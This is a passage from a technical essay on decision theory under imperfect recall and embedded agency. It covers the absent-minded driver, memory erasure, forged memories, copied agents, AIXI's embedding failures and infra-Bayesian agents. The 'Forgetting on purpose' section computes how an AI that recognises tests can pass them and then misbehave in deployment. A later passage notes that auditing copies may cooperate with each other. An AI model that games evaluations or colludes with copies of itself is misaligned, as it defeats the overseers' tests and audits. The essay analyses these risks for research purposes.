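He has to randomise afresh at each junction. A single toss at the bar would only mix "always exit" with "always continue", and no mixture of 0 and 1 is better than 1. Piccione and Rubinstein, following a 1957 result by John Isbell, show that random choice can beat every fixed plan only when an agent may meet the same situation twice on one path without knowing it. (This holds for payoffs that depend on actions and chance. Death in Damascus is different, because Death responds to the agent's probabilities.)

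The trouble starts on the road. If the driver follows the best plan on many trips, he reaches the first junction every time and the second on two trips in three, so 3/5 of his visits are to the first. Suppose that at a junction he gives 3/5 to being at the first one, and treats the choice he makes there as governing the rest of the drive. His average is then

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p).

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 at p = 2/3. So he wants to change his plan, although his preferences are the same and he always knew he would reach a junction. If he continued with probability 1/3 on every trip, he would average only 1.

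When a driver continues less often, a larger share of his visits are to the first junction, so changing his plan changes the beliefs he based it on. The belief and the choice agree only when he continues with probability 4/9. His average payoff is then about 1.19, still below 4/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver may not use any external memory aid. If he could put a coin on the dashboard at the first junction, he would know to exit at the second and would always get 4. The rule is fair because it applies to every driver, but an author has to state it. The best average payoff is 4 for drivers who can use a memory aid, 4/3 for drivers who can only randomise, and 1 for drivers who can do neither.

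The payoff depends only on which exits the driver takes, so this environment meets even the strictest level of dependence. But his two choices are linked, much as the choice and the forecast are in Newcomb's problem. *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out that this link comes only from his imperfect memory and involves no outside predictor.

### What the driver controls

Several replies appeared alongside the 1997 paper, and most of them turn on how much the driver controls from where he is. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. In their view a driver at one junction controls only what he does there. He should take his behaviour at the other junction as given, knowing that he will reason in the same way at both. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction and gives 3/5 to being at the first:

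- Exiting now averages 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing now averages 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

Since the two are equal, he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan passes this test in every decision problem with imperfect recall.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) answer their critics and discuss other routes to the same plan. Itzhak Gilboa splits the driver into two agents, either of whom may come first, and neither of whom controls the other. Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anyone would see the drive this way. They add that Gilboa's agents could agree that one always exits and the other always continues, which averages 2, more than the original driver can get. Joseph Halpern assumes that the driver reconsiders only at the first junction. Piccione and Rubinstein find this hard to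 make sense of, because a driver who has just confirmed his plan has no reason to rule out the second junction. Pierpaolo Battigalli lets the driver change his current action and his plans for situations that the original plan would never reach. Barton Lipman also describes the view that a choice made now binds the driver later, which leads to 4/9.

Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, attributes the paradox to the figure of 3/5. He compares it to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing the memory of the first waking. On waking, "thirders" give heads a probability of 1/3 because they count wakings, while "halfers" stay at 1/2. The driver's figure of 3/5 comes from counting visits the way thirders count wakings, and Schwarz argues that halfers face no paradox.

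An earlier calculation by Adam Grove and Halpern supports him. If each trip keeps its original probability and divides it equally among the junctions visited, the best plan is still worth 4/3 when the driver reaches a junction. If the driver instead assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first junction, the value of the same plan rises to 1.6 on arrival. But in a problem built like Sleeping Beauty, Piccione and Rubinstein offer the agent a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A halfer accepts it at every waking and loses an average of 45 cents.

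A value that rises on arrival need not be a mistake, as Aumann, Hart and Perry show in a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*. Suppose a car leaves the highway at each of two junctions with probability 1/2, and a $30 ticket pays $100 if the car passes both. A passenger should refuse the ticket at the start, because it loses $5 on average. But once on the road, a passenger who doesn't know which junction the car has reached should buy a ticket at every junction. This gains $5 a trip on average, because a ticket bought at the second junction wins half the time.

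In a forum post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Dai prefers a simpler answer, in which the driver works out the best plan again at each junction and carries it out. UDT does this without ever using the probability of being at the first junction. The post also lists weaknesses in the test that Aumann and colleagues propose. A plan can pass without being the best, and if the driver can't randomise, no plan passes. "Always continue" fails, for instance, because a driver who expects to continue at the other junction assigns each junction probability 1/2 and averages 2 by exiting.

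One reader of the post averaged the payoff over visits to junctions instead of over trips, which gives (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p) and a best p of about 0.53. The numerator is twice the average payoff per trip, 4p − 3p², because every trip that pays anything passes through both junctions, so it is also highest at p = 2/3. Dividing by the expected number of visits, 1 + p, moves the maximum because that number depends on the driver's choice of p.

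Piccione and Rubinstein still thought the puzzle was real, and offered a version in which a program calculates the driver's choice at each junction. The driver can then carry out the result, or erase the program and install one that continues with some fixed probability from then on. If the first program's probability of continuing is 2/3 and the replacement's is 1/3, switching appears to have an expected payoff of 1.8, against 1.6 for keeping the first program. The agent therefore has a reason to rewrite itself, although the environment depends only on its actions. A UDT agent would keep the program, because switching lowers the average payoff over whole trips from 4/3 to 1.

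A later paper, *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, argues that the danger of abandoning the plan is only apparent. Piccione and Rubinstein never settled on a resolution, although they called commitment to the original plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". That rule is enough for comparing agents by what they earn per trip. The probability of being at the first junction matters only if the agent has to bet on it.

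### Two presses with the memory erased in between

Erasing an agent's memory can also make two versions of one decision theory choose differently. In a problem from Demski and colleagues, an experimenter tells an agent that it will get $10 for pressing a green button twice, $5 for pressing a red button twice, and nothing for pressing one of each. After the agent presses a button, the experimenter erases its memory of the press but not of the payouts, tells it that this is the second time, and has it choose again.

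An agent that remembered its first press could match it. Without that memory, UDT 1.0 has the same trouble as when the lamp program needed matching presses for both colours, because it chooses its responses to "first press" and "second press" separately. If it assigns a probability above 2/3 to pressing red on the other occasion, it presses red both times and gets $5, while UDT 1.1 gets $10.

Now suppose the experimenter no longer says which press it is, and the two occasions look identical. UDT 1.0 then has only one observation to respond to, and its response will occur twice. Red is therefore worth $5 and green is worth $10, so UDT 1.0 presses green whatever it expected before. The announcement is true and doesn't affect the payouts, but it can cost the agent $5 because it turns one choice into two that have to agree.

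Dai at first assumed that choosing the best action at each point would automatically produce the best overall policy. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* quotes him reporting an apparent counterexample.

Both versions of the button problem are fair, since every agent hears the same things and the payouts depend only on the presses. But they test different abilities, so an author has to specify what the erasure removes: the earlier press, the number of presses so far, the explanation, or the agent's plan. The plan matters in practice because an agent might lose every fact it learned and keep the instruction it drew from them. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a similar case, in which an officer can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still send word whether to fire.

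### When the environment holds the memory

The driver's memory has gaps, but everything he remembers is true. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) also allows false memories. A real machine's memory is a physical part of the world, so in its model the environment produces the agent's entire memory at every step and may put anything in it.

An agent that never acts at random can sometimes detect a false memory by recalculating what it would have done at each point. Suppose a program always presses left when a lamp is green and right when it is red. A record of pressing right on green must be false. But if the environment replaces "red, right" with "green, left", the program can't detect the change, because the new record also matches its rule.

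Shortening an agent's memory is just as hard to detect. Suppose the environment lets the agent's record grow by ten steps, deletes the last five, changes the final remaining observation, and repeats this indefinitely. After 1,000 steps, the agent has a consistent record of about 500 steps and no sign of the 100 alterations. The proof applies to any agent with a deterministic policy, even one with unlimited computing power.

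A reliable clock would show that steps were missing, but the environment could still forge a record of the right length. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that it could do this indefinitely to agents that seek reward or accurate predictions. In some environments such agents eventually settle into predictable behaviour, and the environment can then write records containing exactly the actions they would have taken. An agent that seeks knowledge keeps trying things whose results it can't foresee, so Orseau and Ring expect the environment could fool it only finitely many times. Encrypting the record helps only if the environment lets the agent write to its own memory.

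Their clearest result concerns random behaviour. An environment records which button the agent presses on the second step, then resets the agent's memory to its state just before that press. From then on, it gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses a different button. Otherwise it gives no reward and resets the memory again. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same memory state, so it never gets a reward. With two buttons, an agent that presses at random averages 1/2. As with the driver, randomness helps because the agent needs to act differently in situations it can't tell apart. A deterministic agent with a reliable counter could get a reward of 1 every time.

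This environment is fair at the action level, although it defeats every deterministic agent. But an agent that randomises instead can't check its records by recalculating its past actions, and Orseau and Ring leave open how it could check them.

An agent that can't verify a memory might still estimate how likely the memory is to arise. Orseau and Ring propose giving simpler environments more weight, then adding up how often each one produces the memory. Since the agent doesn't know which step it is at and there may be infinitely many, earlier steps have to count for more. If each step counts half as much as the one before, a memory that appears only at step 1 gets a probability of 1/2 within that environment, and one that appears only at step 10 gets 1/1,024. The estimate also depends on the agent's past actions, which creates a circularity, because what it did depends on how it chooses,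 and how it chooses depends on what it thinks it did. Orseau and Ring avoid this by averaging over every possible sequence of actions, and they suspect that no way of assigning these probabilities is uniquely correct. Anyone who defines an environment with forged memories should therefore specify the probability of forgery instead of leaving each agent to invent one.

### Agents that the environment copies

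Kosoy considers a population of robots, each an ordinary learning agent, in an environment that can copy robots or delete parts of their memories. Copying makes some memories more common than the events they record. Suppose a light shows red half the time and green otherwise, and each robot that sees red becomes ten robots while each robot that sees green is not copied. Afterwards, about 10 out of 11 robots remember red. A robot picked at random would badly overestimate how often the light is red.

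The bias can also shift with time. In one of Kosoy's examples, every robot starts in state 0 and moves to state 1. From then on, a robot in state 0 moves to state 1, and a robot in state 1 becomes two robots, one in each state. The remembered histories are:

| Step | Histories, in equal shares | Share beginning 0, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 010, 011 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0101, 0110, 0111 | 2/3 |

No ordinary probability distribution over histories matches both rows. In this example the shares eventually stabilize, and Kosoy later noted that a robot could then describe its experience with fixed transition probabilities.

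That fails once the robots have a choice of actions. Suppose one action, "toss", puts a robot in state 0 or state 1 with equal chances. A second action doubles the robots in state 0, and a third doubles those in state 1. If all the robots toss, two thirds of them will remember the toss ending in state 0 if they then double state 0, but only one third will if they double state 1. A typical robot's memory of the toss therefore depends on what the robots did afterwards, so Kosoy compares the situation to Newcomb's problem. Kosoy proposes that the robots plan against a set of hypotheses instead of one, and expects this to work for any fixed way of weighting the copies, but has not proved that it achieves the best possible average.

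Whether copying is fair depends partly on whose payoff counts. Suppose a robot in state 0 receives $3 and a robot in state 1 receives nothing. 100 robots each toss a fair coin to determine their state, and the environment then duplicates every robot in state 0. If 50 robots land in each state, there are now 100 robots with $3 and 50 with nothing, an average of $2 per robot. If we first average over the copies of each original robot, and then over the 100 originals, the result is $1.50, the same as without copying. Paying the average over all the final robots therefore rewards a policy for multiplying its lucky copies. This payout rule is legitimate, but the problem must state it, and must copy robots according to their observations or actions, not how they are built.

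### When a better memory hurts

Restoring a memory seems harmless, since an agent can always ignore what it remembers. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure the benefit by dividing an agent's payoff with perfect recall by its payoff without it. For the absent-minded driver, the ratio is 4 divided by 4/3, or 3.

This ratio has proven limits for a single agent that plays as well as possible. If chance plays no part and the agent never meets the same situation twice on one path, memory doesn't improve its result. Otherwise, the agent can lose by failing to tell repeated situations apart or by forgetting the outcome of a random event. For example, a driver who can't distinguish the junctions gets home at most 1/4 of the time, so memory can multiply his best average by at most 4. The loss can grow exponentially with the number of repetitions.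 An agent that must press left n/2 times and then right n/2 times, with its memory reset after each press, succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ at best. As an example of forgetting a random event, suppose one of n equally likely signals appears and the agent must match it twice. If it forgets the signal before the second attempt, it succeeds with probability 1/n at best.

With a second player, a better memory can leave everyone worse off. In one example, Alice has $0.01 and can either keep it or trust Bobble, an investment program. Bobble first goes through a free trial. If it cheats during the trial, Alice gets $0.02 and Bobble gets nothing. If it behaves, it receives her money to invest. If it then behaves again, Bobble gets $2 and Alice gets $1. If it cheats instead, Bobble gets $3 and Alice gets nothing.

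Suppose Bobble can't remember whether the trial is over, and behaves with probability p each time. It averages

2p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − p²,

which is highest at p = 1. Bobble therefore always behaves, Alice trusts it, and both do well. If Bobble can remember the trial, its best plan once trusted is to behave in the trial and then cheat. Alice foresees this and walks away, so Bobble gets nothing and she keeps $0.01. Better memory hurts Bobble here because it chooses after Alice has decided whether to trust it. If Alice could read Bobble's policy, a UDT agent in its place would remember the trial and behave anyway.

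Even a lone agent can do worse with more memory if it improves its policy only one response at a time. Suppose pressing left twice pays $1, pressing right and then left pays one cent, and anything else pays nothing. An agent that forgets its first press can settle only on pressing left both times. An agent that remembers its first press can get stuck on a plan that earns one cent, in which it presses right first and then whichever button it didn't press first. Changing only the first press would earn it nothing, and changing only its response to a first press of left would make no difference, because it never presses left first. Berker and colleagues call this a pathology and remove it with a stricter standard, which requires the plan to make sense even in situations the agent would reach only by an occasional slip.

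Partial memory can harm an agent even under the stricter standard. One example has the same structure as the problem of the red and green buttons, with payoffs of 2 and 1 in place of $10 and $5. If the presses look identical to the agent, only the better policy is stable. If the agent knows which press it is making but not what it pressed before, the worse policy becomes stable too. If the agent fully remembers the first press, the worse policy is no longer stable. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, found a related effect in variants of the driver's problem, where an agent with more information may do worse than one with less.

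### Forgetting on purpose

An author may have good reasons to make an agent forget. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a medical system that screens blood donors and must delete what it learns about unsuitable ones. The paper also treats a team whose members can't communicate as a single agent with imperfect recall, since one member acts without knowing what another saw.

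Testing is another use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests, and an AI system that recognises a test could behave well only while it lasts. Suppose an agent faces two simulated tests and then acts for real, and a single bad act in a test ends everything with a payoff of 0. In the real situation, behaving well pays 1 and behaving badly pays 10. If the agent remembers the tests, it passes both and then behaves badly, for 10. If it can't tell the three occasions apart and behaves well with probability c, it averages

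c² × (c + 10(1 − c)) = 10c² − 9c³.

This peaks at about 1.83 when c = 20/27, or about 74%. The agent then passes both tests 55% of the time and behaves badly for real in 14% of runs. With more tests, the agent does best to behave well more often, and from nine tests onwards, every time. An agent that prefers good behaviour anyway loses nothing by forgetting, so the erasure affects only the agents the test is meant to catch.

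Finding the best policy for a forgetful agent is hard in general, because maximising its average payoff means maximising a polynomial, such as the driver's 4p − 3p², and no known method does this quickly for large problems. Tewolde and colleagues built 61 test problems, some with millions of decision points. A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer finished on 28% of them. A version of regret matching, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better, converged on 90% of the problems.

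Regret matching guarantees less, however. It looks for policies that no single deviation would improve if everything else stayed fixed, which is close to the test that Aumann and colleagues proposed for the driver. Pressing red twice passes that test even when the two presses look identical, since switching one press to green would turn $5 into nothing. Tewolde and colleagues construct a case in which the method stops at a policy arbitrarily far below the best. In the benchmark results they list, it matched the best value wherever the exact solver had finished. An author who uses such a method to set a problem's standard should run it from several starting points, since an agent may beat the standard only because it was too low.

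## Designing an agent whose inner workings can affect the outcome

Thinking gives off heat, takes time and leaves traces that others may be able to read. If any of these affects the payoff, an agent that controls only its official actions can get a lower payoff and be unable to prevent it. Its designer has three options: keep the strict boundary between agent and world and rely on the environment being fair, move the boundary so that internal operations count as actions, or remove the boundary and have the agent predict itself as part of the world.

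### An agent that controls only its output

AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every computable environment, is the best-known agent with a strict boundary between agent and environment. It gives more weight to simpler environments, updates those weights on what it observes, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant picture such an agent as Alexei, a video game player who sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. No computer can run AIXI, but AIXItl, a version with limits on time and program length, is computable in principle.

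Nate Soares devised a game that AIXI always loses when it runs on a machine inside the world. A robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1, and another called Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade if Rob commits first. Omega can't simulate Rob, so it inspects the first eight registers of Rob's memory and trades only if they hold a short program that will clearly carry out Rob's side of the trade. A simple hard-coded program gets the $100. AIXI never does, however often it plays, because it controls only the contents of the output register.

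Omega reads Rob's program, so the game is fair only at the level of source code. Soares admits that the game may look unfair, but he thinks an intelligent agent should be able to work out what Omega wants, since Rob can read Omega's code too. One reply was that AIXItl only needs to be connected to its machine differently. A programmer could run it on a virtual machine inside Rob, treat the whole contents of Rob's registers as its action, and restore it from a backup afterwards. That would satisfy Omega, unless Omega also objected to the backup. So AIXI's failure comes more from where its designer drew the boundary between agent and environment than from how it reasons.

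In Soares's second game, which is closer to ordinary life, Rob and Omega get $2 each if both cooperate. Rob can instead exploit a cooperating Omega for $3, leaving Omega with nothing, but has to do a long calculation to find out how. If Omega defects, both get $1. Omega defects if and only if Rob's machine heats up. In Rob's place, AIXItl would run through a vast number of programs before every move, so its machine would heat up and it would get $1 even if it was going to cooperate. An agent that cooperated without much thought would get $2. Two agents can therefore make the same move and get different payoffs, which breaks the rule that payoffs may depend only on external behaviour, unless heat counts as something the agent does.

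Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers a similar game of Soares's a poor example. An approximation of AIXI that controls which calculations its hardware runs will learn what each one leads to, and the game is unfair to an approximation that doesn't control them. He prefers cases in which the environment interferes with the agent's actions, such as one that Samuel Alexander suggested. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. Suppose a properly cleaned room is worth $10, and on 40% of visits the radiation makes the robot misbehave and do $50 of damage. A visit is then worth 0.6 × $10 − 0.4 × $50 = −$14. AIXI plans its actions and never predicts them. It plans to behave properly on every visit, so it values each one at $10 and keeps going back.

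### Treating actions as something to predict

The obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analyse this as "joint AIXI", which applies one universal predictor to the whole sequence of actions and percepts (observations and rewards). Researchers had generally assumed joint AIXI would fail, but hadn't proved it.

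Joint AIXI's own choices are too complex for any hypothesis it considers. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about those choices, so they assume the worst possible sequence of actions. In their test environment, the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and receives the same number as its reward. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor assigns to the whole sequence of correct rewards shrinks to zero as the sequence gets longer. For ordinary AIXI, that probability always stays above a fixed positive number. The probability of the whole sequence can become very small even if the predictor is never badly wrong. For example, if it gives the correct reward a probability of 90% on each of 100 occasions, the probability of the whole sequence is below 0.00003.

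Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial remedy. The universal predictor's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. If it gives 0.6 to one symbol and 0.3 to the other, we can rescale these to 2/3 and 1/3. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this rescaling, the predictor eventually learns any computable environment without randomness, whatever actions the agent takes. They doubt the result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

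The negative theorem shows that a designer who stops treating the agent as separate from the world can lose a guarantee that the separation provided automatically. It doesn't show that joint AIXI behaves badly, because nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose the actions that defeat its predictor.

### Three designs for one thermometer

Suppose one of two buttons pays $10. A program that guesses averages $5. One that calculates finds the right button 90% of the time and averages $9. Now suppose the environment uses a thermometer to detect when the program calculates, and fines the program $6 each time.

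An agent that ignores side effects expects $9 and gets $3. It may well notice the shortfall, but its list of options contains only the two buttons, so it can't choose to stop calculating.

If the agent's list of options includes calculating, it can try both ways, find that guessing pays $2 more, and guess. If the fine were $3, it would calculate and get $6. But adding ten internal operations that the agent can switch on or off turns two options into 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048, and choosing among them takes calculation, which also gives off heat.

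A self-predicting agent can learn that the rounds in which it calculates are hotter and bring lower rewards. It can also learn that heat makes it press the wrong button. The other two agents miss this second effect because they assume they will press whichever button they choose.

| Design | Learning | Computation | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore side effects | Strongest guarantees, if the environment is fair | Nothing extra | The agent disregards any harm its thinking does |
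| Count operations as actions | The agent must try operations, and some trials are irreversible | Options multiply with every operation | The agent can avoid known side effects, but can also disable itself |
| Predict itself | The agent needs a hypothesis that includes itself | The known general versions need unlimited computing power | The agent can foresee its own malfunctions, but may distrust its later choices |

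### Kosoy's Simulator, Learner and Controller

Kosoy takes the first option, but specifies which side effects her agent ignores and when. The agent has three parts:

- The **Simulator** is a general-purpose computer that runs calculations on request, including rough simulations of possible plans, and reports the results.
- The **Learner** decides which calculations to start and stop, and uses the results to write a program.
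- The **Controller** runs that program, and only the Controller exchanges actions and observations with the outside world.

During training, the Learner and the Simulator exchange messages for a fixed number of steps. During deployment, the Controller runs the finished program.

This split reflects a difference between learning about the world and learning about mathematics. An agent can't in general learn about the world by trial and error, because some mistakes are permanent. It can learn about mathematics that way, given enough computing power, because it can run as many calculations as it likes. This works only if running the calculations has no effects that matter. An agent that worried about each calculation overheating the building might refuse to run the first one, and so never find out whether it was safe. An agent that learns enough mathematics can work out a nearly optimal plan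 for the world under its starting beliefs, so Kosoy has it learn only the mathematics.

Her measure of the agent's loss therefore leaves out the physical side effects of running calculations on the Simulator. It also leaves out any harm within the calculations, such as the suffering of a person simulated in detail. It still fully counts what the Controller's program does in the world.

Kosoy makes another allowance for random choices. She judges the Learner by the worst case its hypotheses allow, so it has to pick some of its experiments at random. If its experiments were predictable, the cases it samples could be exactly the misleading ones. But random sampling causes a problem if the universe contains many copies of the agent. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of drawing a misleading sample, about a thousand copies in a million will draw one. Sampling would look disastrous if,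 in the worst case, the agent were punished whenever any copy drew a misleading sample.

She deals with this by letting the agent borrow the record of a similar policy. In simplified form, with losses between 0 and 1, the loss she counts against a policy μ is

the minimum, over all policies π, of loss(π) + d(π, μ).

Here d is the total variation distance between the training histories that the two policies produce, under the Simulator responses that make it largest. Suppose μ has a 0.001 chance of drawing a misleading sample, and would have a loss of 1 because some copy always draws one. A policy that never draws one has a loss of 0.1. The distance between the two policies is 0.001, so the loss counted against μ is at most 0.101. If μ takes the same risk in 100 separate samples, the distance grows to about 0.095 and the limit rises to about 0.195, so the allowance covers only events that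 are rare over the whole of training.

Kosoy defends both allowances with Yudkowsky's idea of fairness. She thinks an agent should answer for its decisions, and not for its thought process or, in some sense, the exact probabilities behind those decisions. This seems to conflict with environments that respond to action probabilities. Kosoy suspects that her agent will act as FDT recommends after enough rounds if a small change in the probabilities changes the predictor's behaviour by at most a proportional amount. She hasn't proved this, and it would not cover the lamp environment's abrupt fine for pressing with certainty.

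Kosoy accepts that ignoring side effects carries risks. Something inside a simulation might influence the hardware, and the agent's loss would not include that effect. She considers this unlikely during training, when nothing inside the agent has outside observations to learn how to attack from. This is only partly reassuring, because the simulations may include models of the physical world from the agent's starting beliefs, and those models could describe computers like the one it runs on. During deployment, the risk comes from the program that the Controller runs, and the agent does take that program's effects into account. Kosoy also suggests letting the Controller modify the agent to make it safer, although the designer would probably have to shape the agent's starting beliefs carefully.

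Her agent is also less willing than UDT to pay in counterfactual mugging. If the coin is a mathematical fact that the agent hasn't yet worked out, and the same fact settles every round, the agent will eventually learn the fact and stop paying. It will keep paying if each round uses a new fact, for a suitable definition of "new".

### Environments that run copies of the agent

Some environments respond to what the agent would do in situations that never arise. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) presents a library of 25 such "extended environments". Each one takes the agent as an argument along with the history so far, and can run a copy of the agent on a hypothetical history.

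In one of them, Tempting Button, a button appears in a quarter of the rounds. If the agent sees the button, it gets 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. If there is no button, the environment asks a copy of the agent what it would do if there were one, and gives the agent −1 if the copy pushes and 1 if it doesn't. An agent that pushes with probability p averages

0.25 × (2p − 1) + 0.75 × (1 − 2p) = 0.5 − p.

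Never pushing the button is best, although pushing a button that is actually there always gives a higher reward in that round. Four standard learning algorithms of the time did badly over 100,000 steps. Three averaged between −0.45 and −0.50, close to the worst possible result, and the fourth, PPO, averaged −0.24.

Alexander and colleagues also tested a simple modification, the "reality check". The modified agent looks through its record of past actions and checks that each is what it would have done. If one isn't, it repeats its first action from then on. They ran each agent on all 25 environments, and on versions with the rewards reversed, and averaged the rewards per step:

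| Agent | Original | With reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 |
| First action not yet punished | 0.757 | 0.715 |

The crude rule in the last row scored best. It takes the first action that has never led to a punishment after the current observation. Alexander and colleagues attribute this result to the simplicity of their library. The scores are therefore weak evidence about which algorithm is better at examining itself, which the library was meant to measure.

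The reality check never changes what an agent does after a history that its own choices could have produced. It can affect the agent's score only when an environment simulates the agent on a false history, which contains actions the agent would never have taken. The agent and its modified version therefore have the same external behaviour but score differently in some of these environments, which makes those environments unfair by the stricter rule. They are fair if an environment may depend on the agent's complete policy, including its responses to false histories. An author who lets an environment simulate the agent should say which histories the environment may give the simulation.

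The method also assumes that running a copy has no effect on the real agent. Alexander and colleagues point out that the assumption fails if the agent reads and writes files on disk, because the copy can change files that the real agent will use later.

### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed version of the third design. Unlike most learning agents, which have beliefs about environments, its agents have beliefs about universes, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. Such an agent updates on its own actions as well as their results, so its choices can be evidence about the world.

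The main example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before. Each agent cares only about the current round. It plays against an exact copy of itself but doesn't know this. It gives some probability to facing a copy and otherwise expects an opponent whose policy is drawn independently at random.

Against a copy, cooperating brings $2 and defecting $1. Against an independent opponent, cooperating brings $1 less than defecting. The agent therefore cooperates when it thinks the opponent is more likely than not to be a copy. Every round in which both make the same move raises that probability. If the starting probability is α and a randomly drawn policy has probability m of having defected throughout, then after a run of mutual defections the probability of a copy is

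α / (α + (1 − α)m).

Let α be 20%, and let m be 55% after one round, 32.5% after two and 21.25% after three. The probability of facing a copy then rises from 20% to 31%, 43% and 54%, so both agents defect for three rounds and cooperate from the fourth onwards. But m can't fall below the prior probability of a policy that always defects. If that prior is 10%, agents with an α of 9% will defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be high because a universe with two identical agents takes less information to describe than one with two different agents.

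This cooperation also creates a safety risk. It is desirable in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a company that used one copy of a program to audit another would not want the copies to reason this way.

This design requires much more computation. The agent's predictions are sure to become accurate if its hypotheses include the true universe, which contains the agent. But adding the agent to its own list of hypotheses changes its beliefs, which changes its behaviour, which changes what the list has to include. Joint AIXI fails because of this circularity. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the problem by using reflective oracles, idealised devices that can answer questions about programs that use the same device. They also construct an alternative, a universal predictor that the programs in its own hypotheses can consult, but engineers could build neither the oracles nor this predictor.

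Wyeth's version of the design also uses reflective oracles, and handles the cleaning robot well. If radiation sometimes replaces the robot's chosen action with a random one, the robot can learn how it behaves in that room and stay out. The design does less well if radiation always swaps left and right, because a robot that wants to go left will choose left and go right. Wyeth finds this acceptable because he thinks a decision theory should tell an agent which action to want.

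An agent that predicts its own actions may not trust itself to follow through on a plan. In Wyeth's example, an agent that swims very well wants to reach another island, but once in the water it could choose to sink. If the other island is worth $10, staying put $5 and drowning −$100, the agent should jump in only if it is more than about 95% sure that it will then swim. If it has never jumped before, it may have little evidence either way. An agent that simply planned both steps would jump and swim, but it couldn't consider that radiation might interfere with its strokes.

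Wyeth offered a theorem that a small amount of self-distrust harms the agent only slightly. He has since added a note saying that the proof is broken and that he doesn't think the theorem is true as stated. For now, a designer who wants a self-predicting agent to trust its later choices has to build in that trust, much as the self-modification theorems assume it.

### Planning for the worst case

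A designer may not know whether anyone is measuring the agent's heat or reading its files. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Kosoy helped develop, separates risks that have known probabilities from uncertainty that gives no basis for a probability. The agent averages over the first and assumes the worst about the second. In the thermometer example, an ordinary Bayesian agent chooses to calculate if it thinks the chance of a thermometer is below 2/3. An infra-Bayesian agent with no basis for a probability guesses, because guessing earns $5 and the worst result of calculating is $3.

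The theory also changes how an agent learns. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent keeps their contribution to a policy's expected value as a fixed amount. Suppose a policy earns $6 if a fair coin lands heads and $8 if it lands tails. After seeing heads, the agent still values the policy at $7, which is half of $6 plus the stored $4 from tails. The stored amount doesn't affect the agent's choice if it has only one hypothesis, but if it has several, the amount can determine which one is the worst case. It also keeps the agent from abandoning a plan just because it has seen part of the outcome.

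In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agents of this kind, for small problems without changing states. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent one-boxes when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55 and two-boxes when it is below, which is optimal. It makes this choice by comparing whole policies, which avoids the problem that Bell and colleagues' learners had. But it is given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn.

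In another task, one arm of a slot machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change every round, and an adversary may be choosing them. The agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. At worst, it earns 0.3 a round less than it could have. If it always picked the first arm, the shortfall could be 0.5. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent would make the same choice if it considered all the allowed probabilities equally likely.

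In the most informative task, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The task also has a trap, because in risky worlds the 0.7 arm occasionally loses the agent 1,000. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true world.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
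|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does no better than a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs, and far better than one with badly mistaken beliefs. In mostly safe worlds, its caution leads to a regret of 39.6, as much as an agent would lose by pulling the worse arm 99 times. Worst-case planning therefore suits side effects that could be disastrous and are hard to estimate, but it is a poor way to handle minor ones, such as a thermometer that might cost a few cents.

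### A checklist for an agent with readable notes

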